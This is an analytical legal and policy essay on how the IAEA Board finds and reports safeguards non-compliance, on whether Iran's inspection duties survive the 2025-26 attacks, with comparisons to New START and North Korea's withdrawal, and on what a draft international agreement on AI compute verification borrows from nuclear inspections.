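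A state that sends a monthly accounting report two days late is in non-compliance under the glossary's definition but not under Carlson's. Carlson's definition fits Article XII.C better, because the drafters can hardly have wanted the Security Council to be told of every late report. But it still requires somebody to decide what is essential. Paragraph 19 cannot serve as the definition either, because, as Fisher and Mayhew point out, the agency may be unable to verify anything at a plant in a war zone through no fault of the state.

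It is also unclear whether the Board must report non-compliance after finding it. Article XII.C says that the Board "shall" report, while paragraph 19 says that it "may". Carlson reads "may" as letting the Board act on strong suspicion, not as permission to keep a finding to itself. The IAEA's Legal Adviser took the opposite view in 2009, telling the Board that the term has "no defined meaning" and does not oblige it to act. The Statute's wording supports Carlson, but the Board's practice supports the Legal Adviser, since the Board waited more than four months to report Iran after its 2005 finding and 15 months after its June 2025 finding.

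No text sets a standard of proof. Carlson argues for the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding, under which the Board must think diversion more likely than not before concluding that it happened. The Board may not conclude that an activity is for weapons just because its purpose is unknown. But if a state has failed to declare something, Carlson would expect the state to show that the failure had nothing to do with diversion, which would be very hard to do for a secret enrichment plant.

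The Syrian case tested how much evidence the Board would require. Syria had cleared the bombed site, so the agency relied on photographs, satellite images and samples. It found that the building's features matched a known type of reactor and did not fit Syria's claim that the building was for missiles. Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, called the conclusion the agency's "best assessment". Findlay reports that some former American and IAEA officials thought it was new for the Board to act on an assessment instead of definitive proof. Only 17 of the 35 members voted for the finding, with six against and 11 abstaining.

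The assessment was right, as inspectors confirmed in 2026. But a standard of "more likely than not" allows many errors. If the Board acted on ten cases and was 60% sure of each, it should expect to be wrong in about four. That error rate is acceptable when the result is a demand for answers, but much less so when another government treats the finding as grounds for war. Alvira stresses that a finding of non-compliance does not establish that a state has a secret weapons programme, and notes that Israel attacked Iran the day after the June 2025 finding.

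### Iran, 2003 to 2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, first tried quiet diplomacy. He visited Iran with inspectors in February 2003, when Iran admitted that Natanz was an enrichment plant. The inspectors verified that Iran had imported uranium hexafluoride without declaring it. Findlay traces how the Board handled the case afterward.

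| Date | What the Secretariat reported | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | "Failures" to report material, facilities and activities | Expressed concern in a chairman's summary |
| November 2003 | A policy of concealment, with "breaches" of the duty to comply | Repeated the word "breaches" in a resolution |
| June 2004 | Good progress, but open questions about enrichment | Deplored Iran's incomplete cooperation |
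| November 2004 | Progress in correcting past breaches, but uneven cooperation | Welcomed a new deal between Iran and European governments |
| September 2005 | Important questions still open after two and a half years | Found non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but did not report Iran to the Council |
| February 2006 | Iran was removing IAEA seals from enrichment equipment | Voted to report Iran to the Council by 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions |

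The Secretariat never used the word "non-compliance" in these reports. ElBaradei avoided it because he did not want to prejudge the Board's decision. He had asked the IAEA's lawyers whether he could leave the word out, and they advised that he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance, and that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing in law. Nobody had needed to ask before, because in earlier cases the Board had broadly agreed on what to do.

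This time it did not. The United States wanted a quick finding so that the Security Council could impose sanctions. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want the Council involved yet. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in October 2003 and again in November 2004, and both deals collapsed. After Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won the presidency in June 2005, Iran restarted uranium conversion, the step before enrichment, and the Europeans lost patience.

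The delay gave diplomacy time and, while the deals held, limited Iran's enrichment work, but it was bad for the law. The Board had known since November 2003 about most of the breaches that it called non-compliance in 2005. In the meantime, Iran's cooperation and the mood of other governments had changed. The Board could have found non-compliance in 2003 and put off the report to the Council, as it did in September 2005, when Russia and China opposed a referral. But while both sides assumed that a finding of non-compliance would send Iran to the Council, they argued over whether to use the term.

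The dispute began over Iran's undeclared activities, but the referral led to a new duty to stop declared ones as well. In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, and in December it imposed sanctions in a binding resolution. Iran's safeguards agreement does not prohibit enrichment under inspection.

### South Korea and Egypt

While the Board was debating Iran, it was also considering two other states that had failed to declare nuclear work. South Korea disclosed in 2004 that its scientists had used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000 and had separated a little plutonium in the 1980s. Egypt had failed to report some of its uranium and small experiments with it. The Board regarded both cases as very serious, according to Carlson, but did not find either state in non-compliance.

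Under the glossary's definition, it should have. Carlson explains the outcome by asking whether an undeclared activity could be part of a plan to get a weapon, which depends on how much material was involved, how suitable it was, and whether there were signs of weapons research. Carlson sees the regulators in both countries as poorly trained or not independent enough. Fisher and Mayhew add that states that avoided referral had usually cooperated and resolved the problem quickly.

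The scale and purpose of a country's nuclear work seem to have mattered more than its cooperation. Libya also cooperated, but the Board found it in non-compliance in the same year as South Korea's disclosure. Libya had been developing an enrichment capability and had acquired documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

That distinction is defensible, but the Board never stated it as a rule. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, argued in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* that Iran had tried to exploit inconsistencies in how the agency reported these cases. Iran's conduct was far worse than South Korea's, but Iran could point out that an American ally had secretly enriched uranium without a finding against it, and the Board had no published test to cite in reply.

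### A political body judging a legal question

Whether a state has broken an agreement is a legal question, and at the IAEA the governments on the Board decide it by vote. States that lose the vote regularly object. When the Board voted in September 2026 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, Russia, China and Iran said the decision "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

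The claim about legal basis is weak, since Article XII.C gives this decision to the Board and every member of the IAEA has accepted the Statute. On the complaint about politics, Findlay accepts that controversy is unavoidable when governments with different interests decide, but thinks the system works as long as the Secretariat supplies accurate facts and leaves the verdict to the Board. On that view, ElBaradei was right to avoid the word "non-compliance". Australia disagreed in 2003, arguing that by withholding the word, the Secretariat had let politics into what should have been a technical recommendation.

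The Statute's text supports Australia's position, because it requires inspectors to report "any non-compliance". Findlay's division of labour can still work if the Secretariat says plainly which articles a state has failed to observe, as the Legal Adviser did over Arak in 2009. The Board can then decide how serious the failure is and whether to report it to the Security Council, since governments should make those political judgements.

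That still leaves nobody independent to check whether the Secretariat and the Board have read the agreement correctly. Other treaties provide such a check. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, for example, a council of governments decides disputes between members, and a state that loses can appeal to the ICJ. A state that the IAEA's Board has found in non-compliance has no such appeal. It has to persuade the Board to reverse its finding, which took Syria 15 years and a change of government.

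## Whether inspection duties survive attack, suspension and withdrawal

Most of the disputes so far were about how much access an agreement gave inspectors. A state can also accept that it owed them access but argue that later events have released it. Iran has argued since the attacks of June 2025 that inspecting its bombed nuclear sites is impossible. Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty with the United States in 2023, and North Korea left the NPT in 2003.

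### Iran from June to November 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. In its resolution (IAEA, 2025), the Board accused Iran of "sanitizing locations" and of failing to give a credible explanation for uranium particles. It also found, under Article 19 of Iran's agreement, that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. The Board delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council to give it more time.

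The Board made the finding in June 2025 and only recalled it in June 2026. The Arms Control Association wrongly dates it to June 2026 and presents it as a response to Iran's refusals after the attacks. The order of events matters legally because the finding concerns Iran's conduct from 2019 to early June 2025, which no later attack can excuse.

Israel began attacking Iran the next day and continued until 24 June. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. According to the IAEA, the attacks affected seven plants that had held declared nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the agency that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi answered that Iran had to declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded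 plant. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Iran broke IAEA seals and moved containers after the first strikes.

The IAEA stopped its inspections in Iran when the attacks began. It reported that Iran agreed to this, and that by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for safety reasons.

Iran's parliament then passed a bill suspending cooperation with the agency. Of the 223 members present, 221 voted for it, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*. President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July. The suspension was to last until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions were met, including respect for Iran's sovereignty, security for its nuclear sites and scientists, and recognition of a right to enrich uranium. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes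 on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* points out that the law left it unclear who was supposed to give these assurances. On 3 July, Araghchi said that Iran remained committed to the NPT and its safeguards agreement, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025).

In August Iran sent the agency a draft of "a new Arrangement". For undamaged plants, the agency would submit requests "on a case by case basis". For damaged ones, Iran would send a report within a month of the two sides finalising the arrangement, and they would negotiate over cooperation only after that. The agency had a right to inspect on notice, but under the draft it would have had to ask, and Iran could have refused.

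Grossi denied that Iran could suspend the safeguards agreement but offered to adapt inspections to its security concerns. On 9 September he and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo. Iran agreed to report on the affected plants and their material "at the earliest possible time", and the agency would keep notifying Iran of inspections at the other plants. The IAEA described both sides' legal rights and obligations as unchanged. The compromise set no deadline for Iran's report, and Iran never submitted it.

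Later that month Britain, France and Germany completed a procedure that restored the Security Council's earlier sanctions resolutions on Iran. Pezeshkian said Iran would not leave the NPT in response, but Iran announced it would suspend the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Some inspections went ahead anyway. By 11 November Iran had counted 11 since the end of August, at the Bushehr power plant and research facilities in Tehran but not at any of the bombed plants.

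On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding precise information and access "without delay". Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, attributes the termination to the resolution. The Western governments behind the resolution thus lost the only procedure both sides had accepted, though in ten weeks that procedure had produced neither a report nor a visit to an affected plant.

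### The 2026 war and the report to the Security Council

On 29 January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that declared material was still in peaceful use. Iran replied on 2 February that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Later that month Grossi attended two rounds of indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva, the second on 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its inspections for a second time. By the end of March the agency had seen damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant, and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

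Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1 June. On 10 June the Board called it "essential and urgent" for Iran to supply complete information on its nuclear material and to grant access. It added that the safeguards agreement "cannot be unilaterally amended or suspended", according to the text published by the IAEA.

A week later, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, Grossi said the memorandum required access for inspectors, while Iran said key sites would stay closed until a final deal. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), said in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the United States broke the memorandum after three weeks and resumed its attacks.

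Iran admitted no inspectors between the agency's June and September reports. The United States, Britain, France and Germany then asked the Board to report Iran to the Security Council. Their statement, published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), lists five meetings since June 2025 at which the Board had refrained from doing so. On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

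| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded information and access without delay | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Called access urgent and ruled out unilateral suspension | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The same governments sat on the Board for the last three votes, because its membership changes only after the General Conference each September. Iran therefore lost the support of governments that had earlier abstained, despite the second war. The gain for its critics was mostly symbolic, because Russia and China, which both voted against the report, can veto any action by the Security Council.

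After the vote, Pezeshkian said that Iran was willing to accept verification, but only within a diplomatic agreement. Grossi wants inspections first. Rauf quotes him as calling the establishment of the facts through inspections "a prerequisite for any agreement". In October he told the Security Council that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

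In November Iran told the agency in writing that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president. It also stated a "firm commitment" to resume safeguards once conditions allowed. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back.

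When the Board met the following week, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that there was "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out of the affected plants (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Najafi answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous three months.

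### The missing uranium

The agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025. It is based on Iran's own reports, earlier inspections and the plants' operating records.

| Enrichment and form | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Up to 2%, hexafluoride | 2,391.1 |
| Up to 5%, hexafluoride | 6,024.4 |
| Up to 20%, hexafluoride | 184.1 |
| Up to 60%, hexafluoride | 440.9 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 |
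| Total | 9,874.9 |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and the other 8 kg is an estimate. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs.

The agency says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of counts, seals and camera images it uses to track material. Inspectors will therefore have to measure everything again when they return, and the result may not be conclusive. If Iran showed inspectors 400 kg of its most enriched uranium and said that the other 41 kg lay under a collapsed tunnel, the agency would have no seals or recordings to check the claim against. Those 41 kg would be about enough for one bomb. In its annual statement for 2025, the agency drew no conclusion about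 the declared material in Iran that it had been unable to verify.

### Does the war excuse Iran?

Najafi relied on the Vienna Convention's articles on impossibility of performance (61) and a fundamental change of circumstances (62). In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice treated these articles as largely stating general law. That law also applies to agreements with the IAEA. Hungary had abandoned a joint project with Czechoslovakia, and the Court rejected its arguments that impossibility and changed circumstances had released it.

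Article 61 covers the disappearance or destruction of an object "indispensable for the execution of the treaty". A state may end the treaty if the loss is permanent, but may only suspend it if the loss is temporary. The most important object here is the nuclear material, and Iran has not said that it is gone. If the bombing destroyed or scattered some of it, Iran has a duty to say so.

Iran could answer that no one can safely inspect a ruined enrichment hall. In the Danube case, however, the Court gave weight to the treaty's provisions for adjusting the works by negotiation. Iran's agreement similarly allows for special limits on access in unusual circumstances, changes to the subsidiary arrangements, and consultations on any question about applying it.

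Iran would find it even harder to rely on Article 62. The article applies only if the parties did not foresee the change in circumstances, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. The attacks have made inspections more dangerous, but Iran still has the same duties to report its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Iraq repeatedly bombed the unfinished Bushehr plant in the 1980s, and Iran remained in its safeguards agreement.

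The procedure for suspending a treaty also weakens Iran's case. Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other party in writing, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If the other party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. Iran's law of July 2025 suspended cooperation at once. The agency and the Board have objected, and Iran could have taken the question to arbitration under Article 22 of its agreement.

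Najafi avoided this problem by telling the Board that Iran "has neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations" and was unable to perform them. But Articles 61 and 62 are grounds for ending or suspending a treaty. A state that says a treaty still applies but that it has an excuse for not performing it is relying on force majeure, which belongs to a different part of international law. The excuse lasts only while an event beyond the state's control makes performance materially impossible, so each duty needs a separate test.

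During the bombing, Iran had a good excuse for keeping inspectors away, and the agency had withdrawn them. That excuse is much weaker for undamaged plants between the attacks. According to Newsday, Najafi told the Board in June 2026 that Iran had granted access to "all unaffected facilities". If so, visits were possible despite the threats he described. Bombed halls may contain unexploded munitions or toxic uranium hexafluoride, which would justify delay and special precautions. But Iran has mainly cited the risk of another attack as its reason for refusing, and that risk makes inspections dangerous, not impossible.

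The attacks give Iran the least excuse for missing paperwork, which it can complete without admitting anyone to a damaged building. Article 68 of its safeguards agreement requires it to send the agency a special report "without delay", because the bombing of seven plants could clearly have caused a loss of nuclear material. According to the Australian Embassy in Vienna, Australia has expressed regret to the agency's Board over the missing report and objected to Iran's "picking and choosing" when to give access.

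### Security and the claim that the agreement did not foresee war

Iran's strongest objection to the special report is that it could serve as a list of targets. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, has said that letting inspectors into damaged sites could mean "handing sensitive information to its enemies". In November 2026 Iran also complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

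A small incident gave Iran a further reason for distrust. After an inspection at Fordow in May 2025, two inspectors mistakenly took several pages describing the plant's interior back to Vienna. The agency returned the pages within two weeks and said they did not compromise the plant's security. Iran called their removal a breach of the agreement and objected to both inspectors.

The safeguards agreement has no general exception for national security, but it allows sensitive information to be handled discreetly. Iran could let a few inspectors read the special report in Tehran, without copying it, and give exact storage locations only when they were about to visit. The agency had already offered to examine the new Isfahan plant's documents in Tehran. *Safeguards in wartime situation*, a short analysis on the blog Soldier of the Pen, also favours continuing inspections, with special measures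 to keep their results and the material's location confidential.

Kamalvandi has separately argued that the safeguards agreement covers "normal conditions, not wartime situations" (Iran Daily, *IAEA Safeguards Agreement fails to address post-war conditions*). Articles 20 to 22 do not permit amendments in exceptional circumstances, contrary to his claim, but their dispute procedure could help the parties agree on how to inspect bombed sites.

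The negotiating record may not support Iran's position either. An Iranian account in Iran Daily says that in 1970 Australia asked whether one of the model agreement's articles covered wartime. An agency official reportedly replied that it officially did not, but that in practice there was "no alternative" to such an interpretation. Iran takes this as proof of a gap. But if the account is accurate, the "no alternative" remark suggests that the official expected the article to apply in wartime anyway.

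Iran could make a better argument from the law on how armed conflict affects treaties. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2011 that war does not by itself end or suspend a treaty. But it also proposed that a state defending itself may suspend a treaty to the extent that complying with it is incompatible with self-defence. These proposals are not binding and were written for treaties between states. Their reasoning could still support withholding the exact location of uranium during an attack. It would not justify withholding the total quantity, or refusing for more than a year to discuss a safer way to report.

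Even if Iran had valid grounds to suspend its safeguards agreement, it might still have to comply with it. In Resolution 1929 of 2010, the Security Council ordered Iran to comply "fully and without qualification" with the agreement. According to the IAEA, the Board treats that resolution as back in force since 28 September 2025. Russia and China deny that the old resolutions are back in force. If they are, Iran also has a duty to comply under the UN Charter, and suspending the agreement would not end that duty.

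Iran's legal case therefore supports delay and unusual precautions, but not a general refusal of inspections. In practice, however, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026) saw no prospect of full safeguards until Iran and the United States agreed on an end to the war and on the nuclear programme's future. The IAEA can offer Iran confidentiality, but it cannot promise that nobody will bomb the sites its inspectors visit.

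### What protects an inspected site from attack

The IAEA's General Conference resolved in 1985 and 1990 that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. Such resolutions are not binding, and an attacker can deny that the facility is peaceful. The Security Council was clearer in 1981, when it unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under safeguards, as a violation of the Charter. It also called the attack a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, but it imposed no sanctions.

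In a petition on the German international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, international lawyers argue that the attacks on Iran's safeguarded sites broke the UN Charter as well as nuclear, environmental and humanitarian law. Their case on the use of force is strong, because the Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and few lawyers extend self-defence to a weapon that a state has not yet built. But Iran owes its safeguards duties to the IAEA, which did not attack it, so an unlawful attack gives Iran claims against the attackers without cancelling those duties.

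The petition also warns against using force to impose agreements. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. This rule does not affect Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement, but it could undermine a new inspection deal that Iran signed under threat of more bombing. A later Iranian government could claim that its predecessor's consent was never valid. The inspections imposed on Iraq in 1991 avoided this problem because they rested on the Security Council's authority.

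India and Pakistan addressed this risk in a 1988 agreement, in which they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of the sites every January. A state under a safeguards agreement also discloses locations, but it receives no such promise in return, because the states most likely to attack it are not parties to the agreement. Kwong (2025), in *The Implications of the Iran Nuclear Crisis Could Stretch Far Beyond Tehran*, warns that other governments may now doubt whether the NPT can protect a legitimate nuclear programme.

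### New START: suspension between equals

New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each on long-range missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Ten of these inspections were for bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. The other eight were for places with only non-deployed systems, such as storage sites. The two governments took disputes to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which met in private and could not impose a decision on either of them.

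The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities. It relied on a clause in the treaty's protocol that allowed temporary exemptions in exceptional cases, and said Western sanctions on flights and visas made it harder for Russian inspectors to travel. The United States replied that nothing prevented them from coming. The commission was due to meet in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the meeting the day before. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in non-compliance for refusing both the inspections and the meeting.

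President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending the treaty. He complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine attack them with drones. One of the bases Ukraine had struck, at Engels, housed bombers covered by the treaty. Russia's foreign ministry also claimed a fundamental change of circumstances, the ground Iran later used.

The treaty allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. Russia had a weaker case than Iran for claiming impossibility, because no inspectors were working at its bases when the drones struck and the danger there was limited. Russia is also a party to the Vienna Convention but did not use the waiting period in Article 65 of that convention.

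The United States responded in kind during 2023 by withholding its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces, stopping most notifications about the movement of missiles and launchers, and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. It described these steps as countermeasures, which international law allows against a state that has broken an obligation if they are proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. It offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance.

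The United States and Russia both said they would respect New START's limits, and each could still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. By early 2025, the State Department could no longer say that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout the previous year. Inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

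The American countermeasures did not bring Russia back, but they kept it from inspecting without being inspected. The IAEA cannot respond to Iran in the same way, because it has no nuclear forces of its own to close to inspection. It can withhold technical assistance and its assurance that Iran's programme is peaceful. But losing technical assistance matters little to a country at war, and Iran has already gone without the assurance for years.

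### Leaving the treaty

A state can lawfully end its inspection duties by withdrawing from the NPT. Article X lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party must give three months' notice to all other parties and the Security Council and explain what those events are, but no one has to approve its reasons.

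The NPT's withdrawal clause also weakens the argument for suspension. Its drafters expected that a party might face a grave threat to its security, and they allowed that party to withdraw if it gave notice and an explanation. A state that stays in the treaty but keeps inspectors out gives the other parties no notice or explanation.

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. In December 2002, after an agreement with the United States collapsed, it removed the IAEA's seals and cameras at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993, before it suspended its first withdrawal.

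That argument is doubtful. The notice period is meant to give other governments time to respond to the danger a state has described, and in 2003 they had one day to respond to new events. On a stricter reading, North Korea had to give fresh notice and could not have left before April 2003. Other parties disputed whether it had left at all, and the NPT's review conferences have never settled the question. In February 2003 the Board again reported North Korea to the Security Council, which took no action. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

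When the three months are over, the comprehensive safeguards agreement normally ends too, and the agency loses its right of access even to material and plants that the state acquired while promising peaceful use. However, older item-specific agreements, which a state usually suspends when a comprehensive one takes effect, can apply again to the plants and material they cover. A supplier may also have kept the right to take back its equipment or fuel.

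A state that withdraws from the NPT remains responsible for violations it committed before it left, as the Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 of 2009. Some governments have proposed that a state in non-compliance should also face consequences for leaving, but the NPT has no such rule. The Council can also impose a new duty to accept inspections. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, it ordered the country to act in line with the NPT and its old safeguards agreement. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under a political deal rather than the Council's order, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009.

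Kwong thinks Iran would have a "fairly straightforward case" for withdrawal, because two nuclear-armed states have attacked its nuclear programme. Leaving would make a decision to build a bomb much harder to detect, though it would not prove that Iran wanted one. During the three-month notice period, Iran would still owe the agency full access, and other governments could offer Iran a reason to stay. Afterwards, only the Security Council's disputed resolutions would still require Iran to accept comprehensive safeguards, and the agency would lose its right to the regular inspections at Bushehr that Iran still allows.

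## What proposals for AI compute say about inspections

No treaty yet gives international inspectors access to AI data centres. Governments that regulate large training runs rely on what companies tell them. The European Union, for example, puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). But the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the reported figures, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

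At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session due in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026, Associated Press). In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work. An incident channel lets one government question another about an accident, but gives neither the right to visit the site and check the answer.

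Britain wants to go further, and hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the plan's four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good.

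The guardrail on independent experts comes closest to inspection, but the announcement does not mention international inspectors or access to data centres. A company could satisfy it by inviting experts it chose itself. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may make the idea more specific. The government is putting international agreement ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable, according to a Politico report relayed in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). Even if it succeeds, the result would probably be a political declaration, which is what the G20 normally issues, and that would not give inspectors a legal right to enter.

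### The draft agreement of November 2025

Researchers outside government have written much more specific rules. The most detailed are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that contains a full draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The institute is an American non-profit that regards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

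The draft measures groups of chips against the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| What the draft limits | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Above 10²² FLOP | The state must report it beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it |
| Further training of a model that already exists | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
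| A training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| A group of connected chips | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | The state must declare it and keep it in a monitored facility |

These limits are low. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*), which is 20 times the threshold for the ban.

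The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A single undeclared group of that size is therefore too slow for a banned run. Twenty such groups could finish one in about five weeks if their owner could make them work together efficiently. The draft forbids owners to link small groups and bans research into training across scattered sites. An inspector who counts the chips in one room needs other evidence to learn that the room is connected to 19 others.

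Within 120 days, each state would have to gather its larger groups of chips into declared facilities and send a new technical body a register of their location, type, quantity and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that a state could not report chips as broken and keep using them.

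The state accepts "continuous on-site verification" at declared facilities. This may include resident inspectors, cameras, power meters, devices on the chips, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. At sites sensitive for national security, the technical body may rely more on automated methods and give foreign inspectors less access.

The draft also requires a state to switch off chips if the technical body decides that its methods cannot provide enough assurance about them. Inspectors or approved devices must confirm that the chips stay off. A state that wants to use its chips therefore has a reason to help the inspectors. By contrast, when the IAEA cannot verify something, it can report this, but the plant may go on running.

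However, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. As worded, this would let either country veto an order to switch off its own chips.

The same problem affects challenge inspections. Any party could request one at a suspected site, and the state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. During that time, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The deadline is much shorter than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, and the exit checks are stricter. But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and the draft does not bar members from voting on their own cases. China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory, while France would have no vote on an inspection in France.

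Scher and colleagues model this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its central feature, which is that an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Convention's Council votes to stop it, and the accused state has no part in that decision. They also compare their own Council to the IAEA's Board, where no state has a veto. For an inspection of either superpower, their draft is weaker than the IAEA's special inspection procedure, because the Board can at least declare access urgent over the state's objection.

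Two other limits would help a state delay inspections. First, the inspected state and the state requesting the inspection must both approve the inspectors. Standing lists of approved inspectors would reduce delays, but a state that kept rejecting candidates, as Iran has done, could still make the 24-hour deadline meaningless. Second, the draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. In the test-ban talks of the 1960s, a quota was meant to let the inspecting side inspect without asking permission, but under this draft it would need permission even within the quota.

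Disputes go to the same Council. A state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft provides no court or arbitrator, and the United States and China could each block the Council's decision in a dispute between them.

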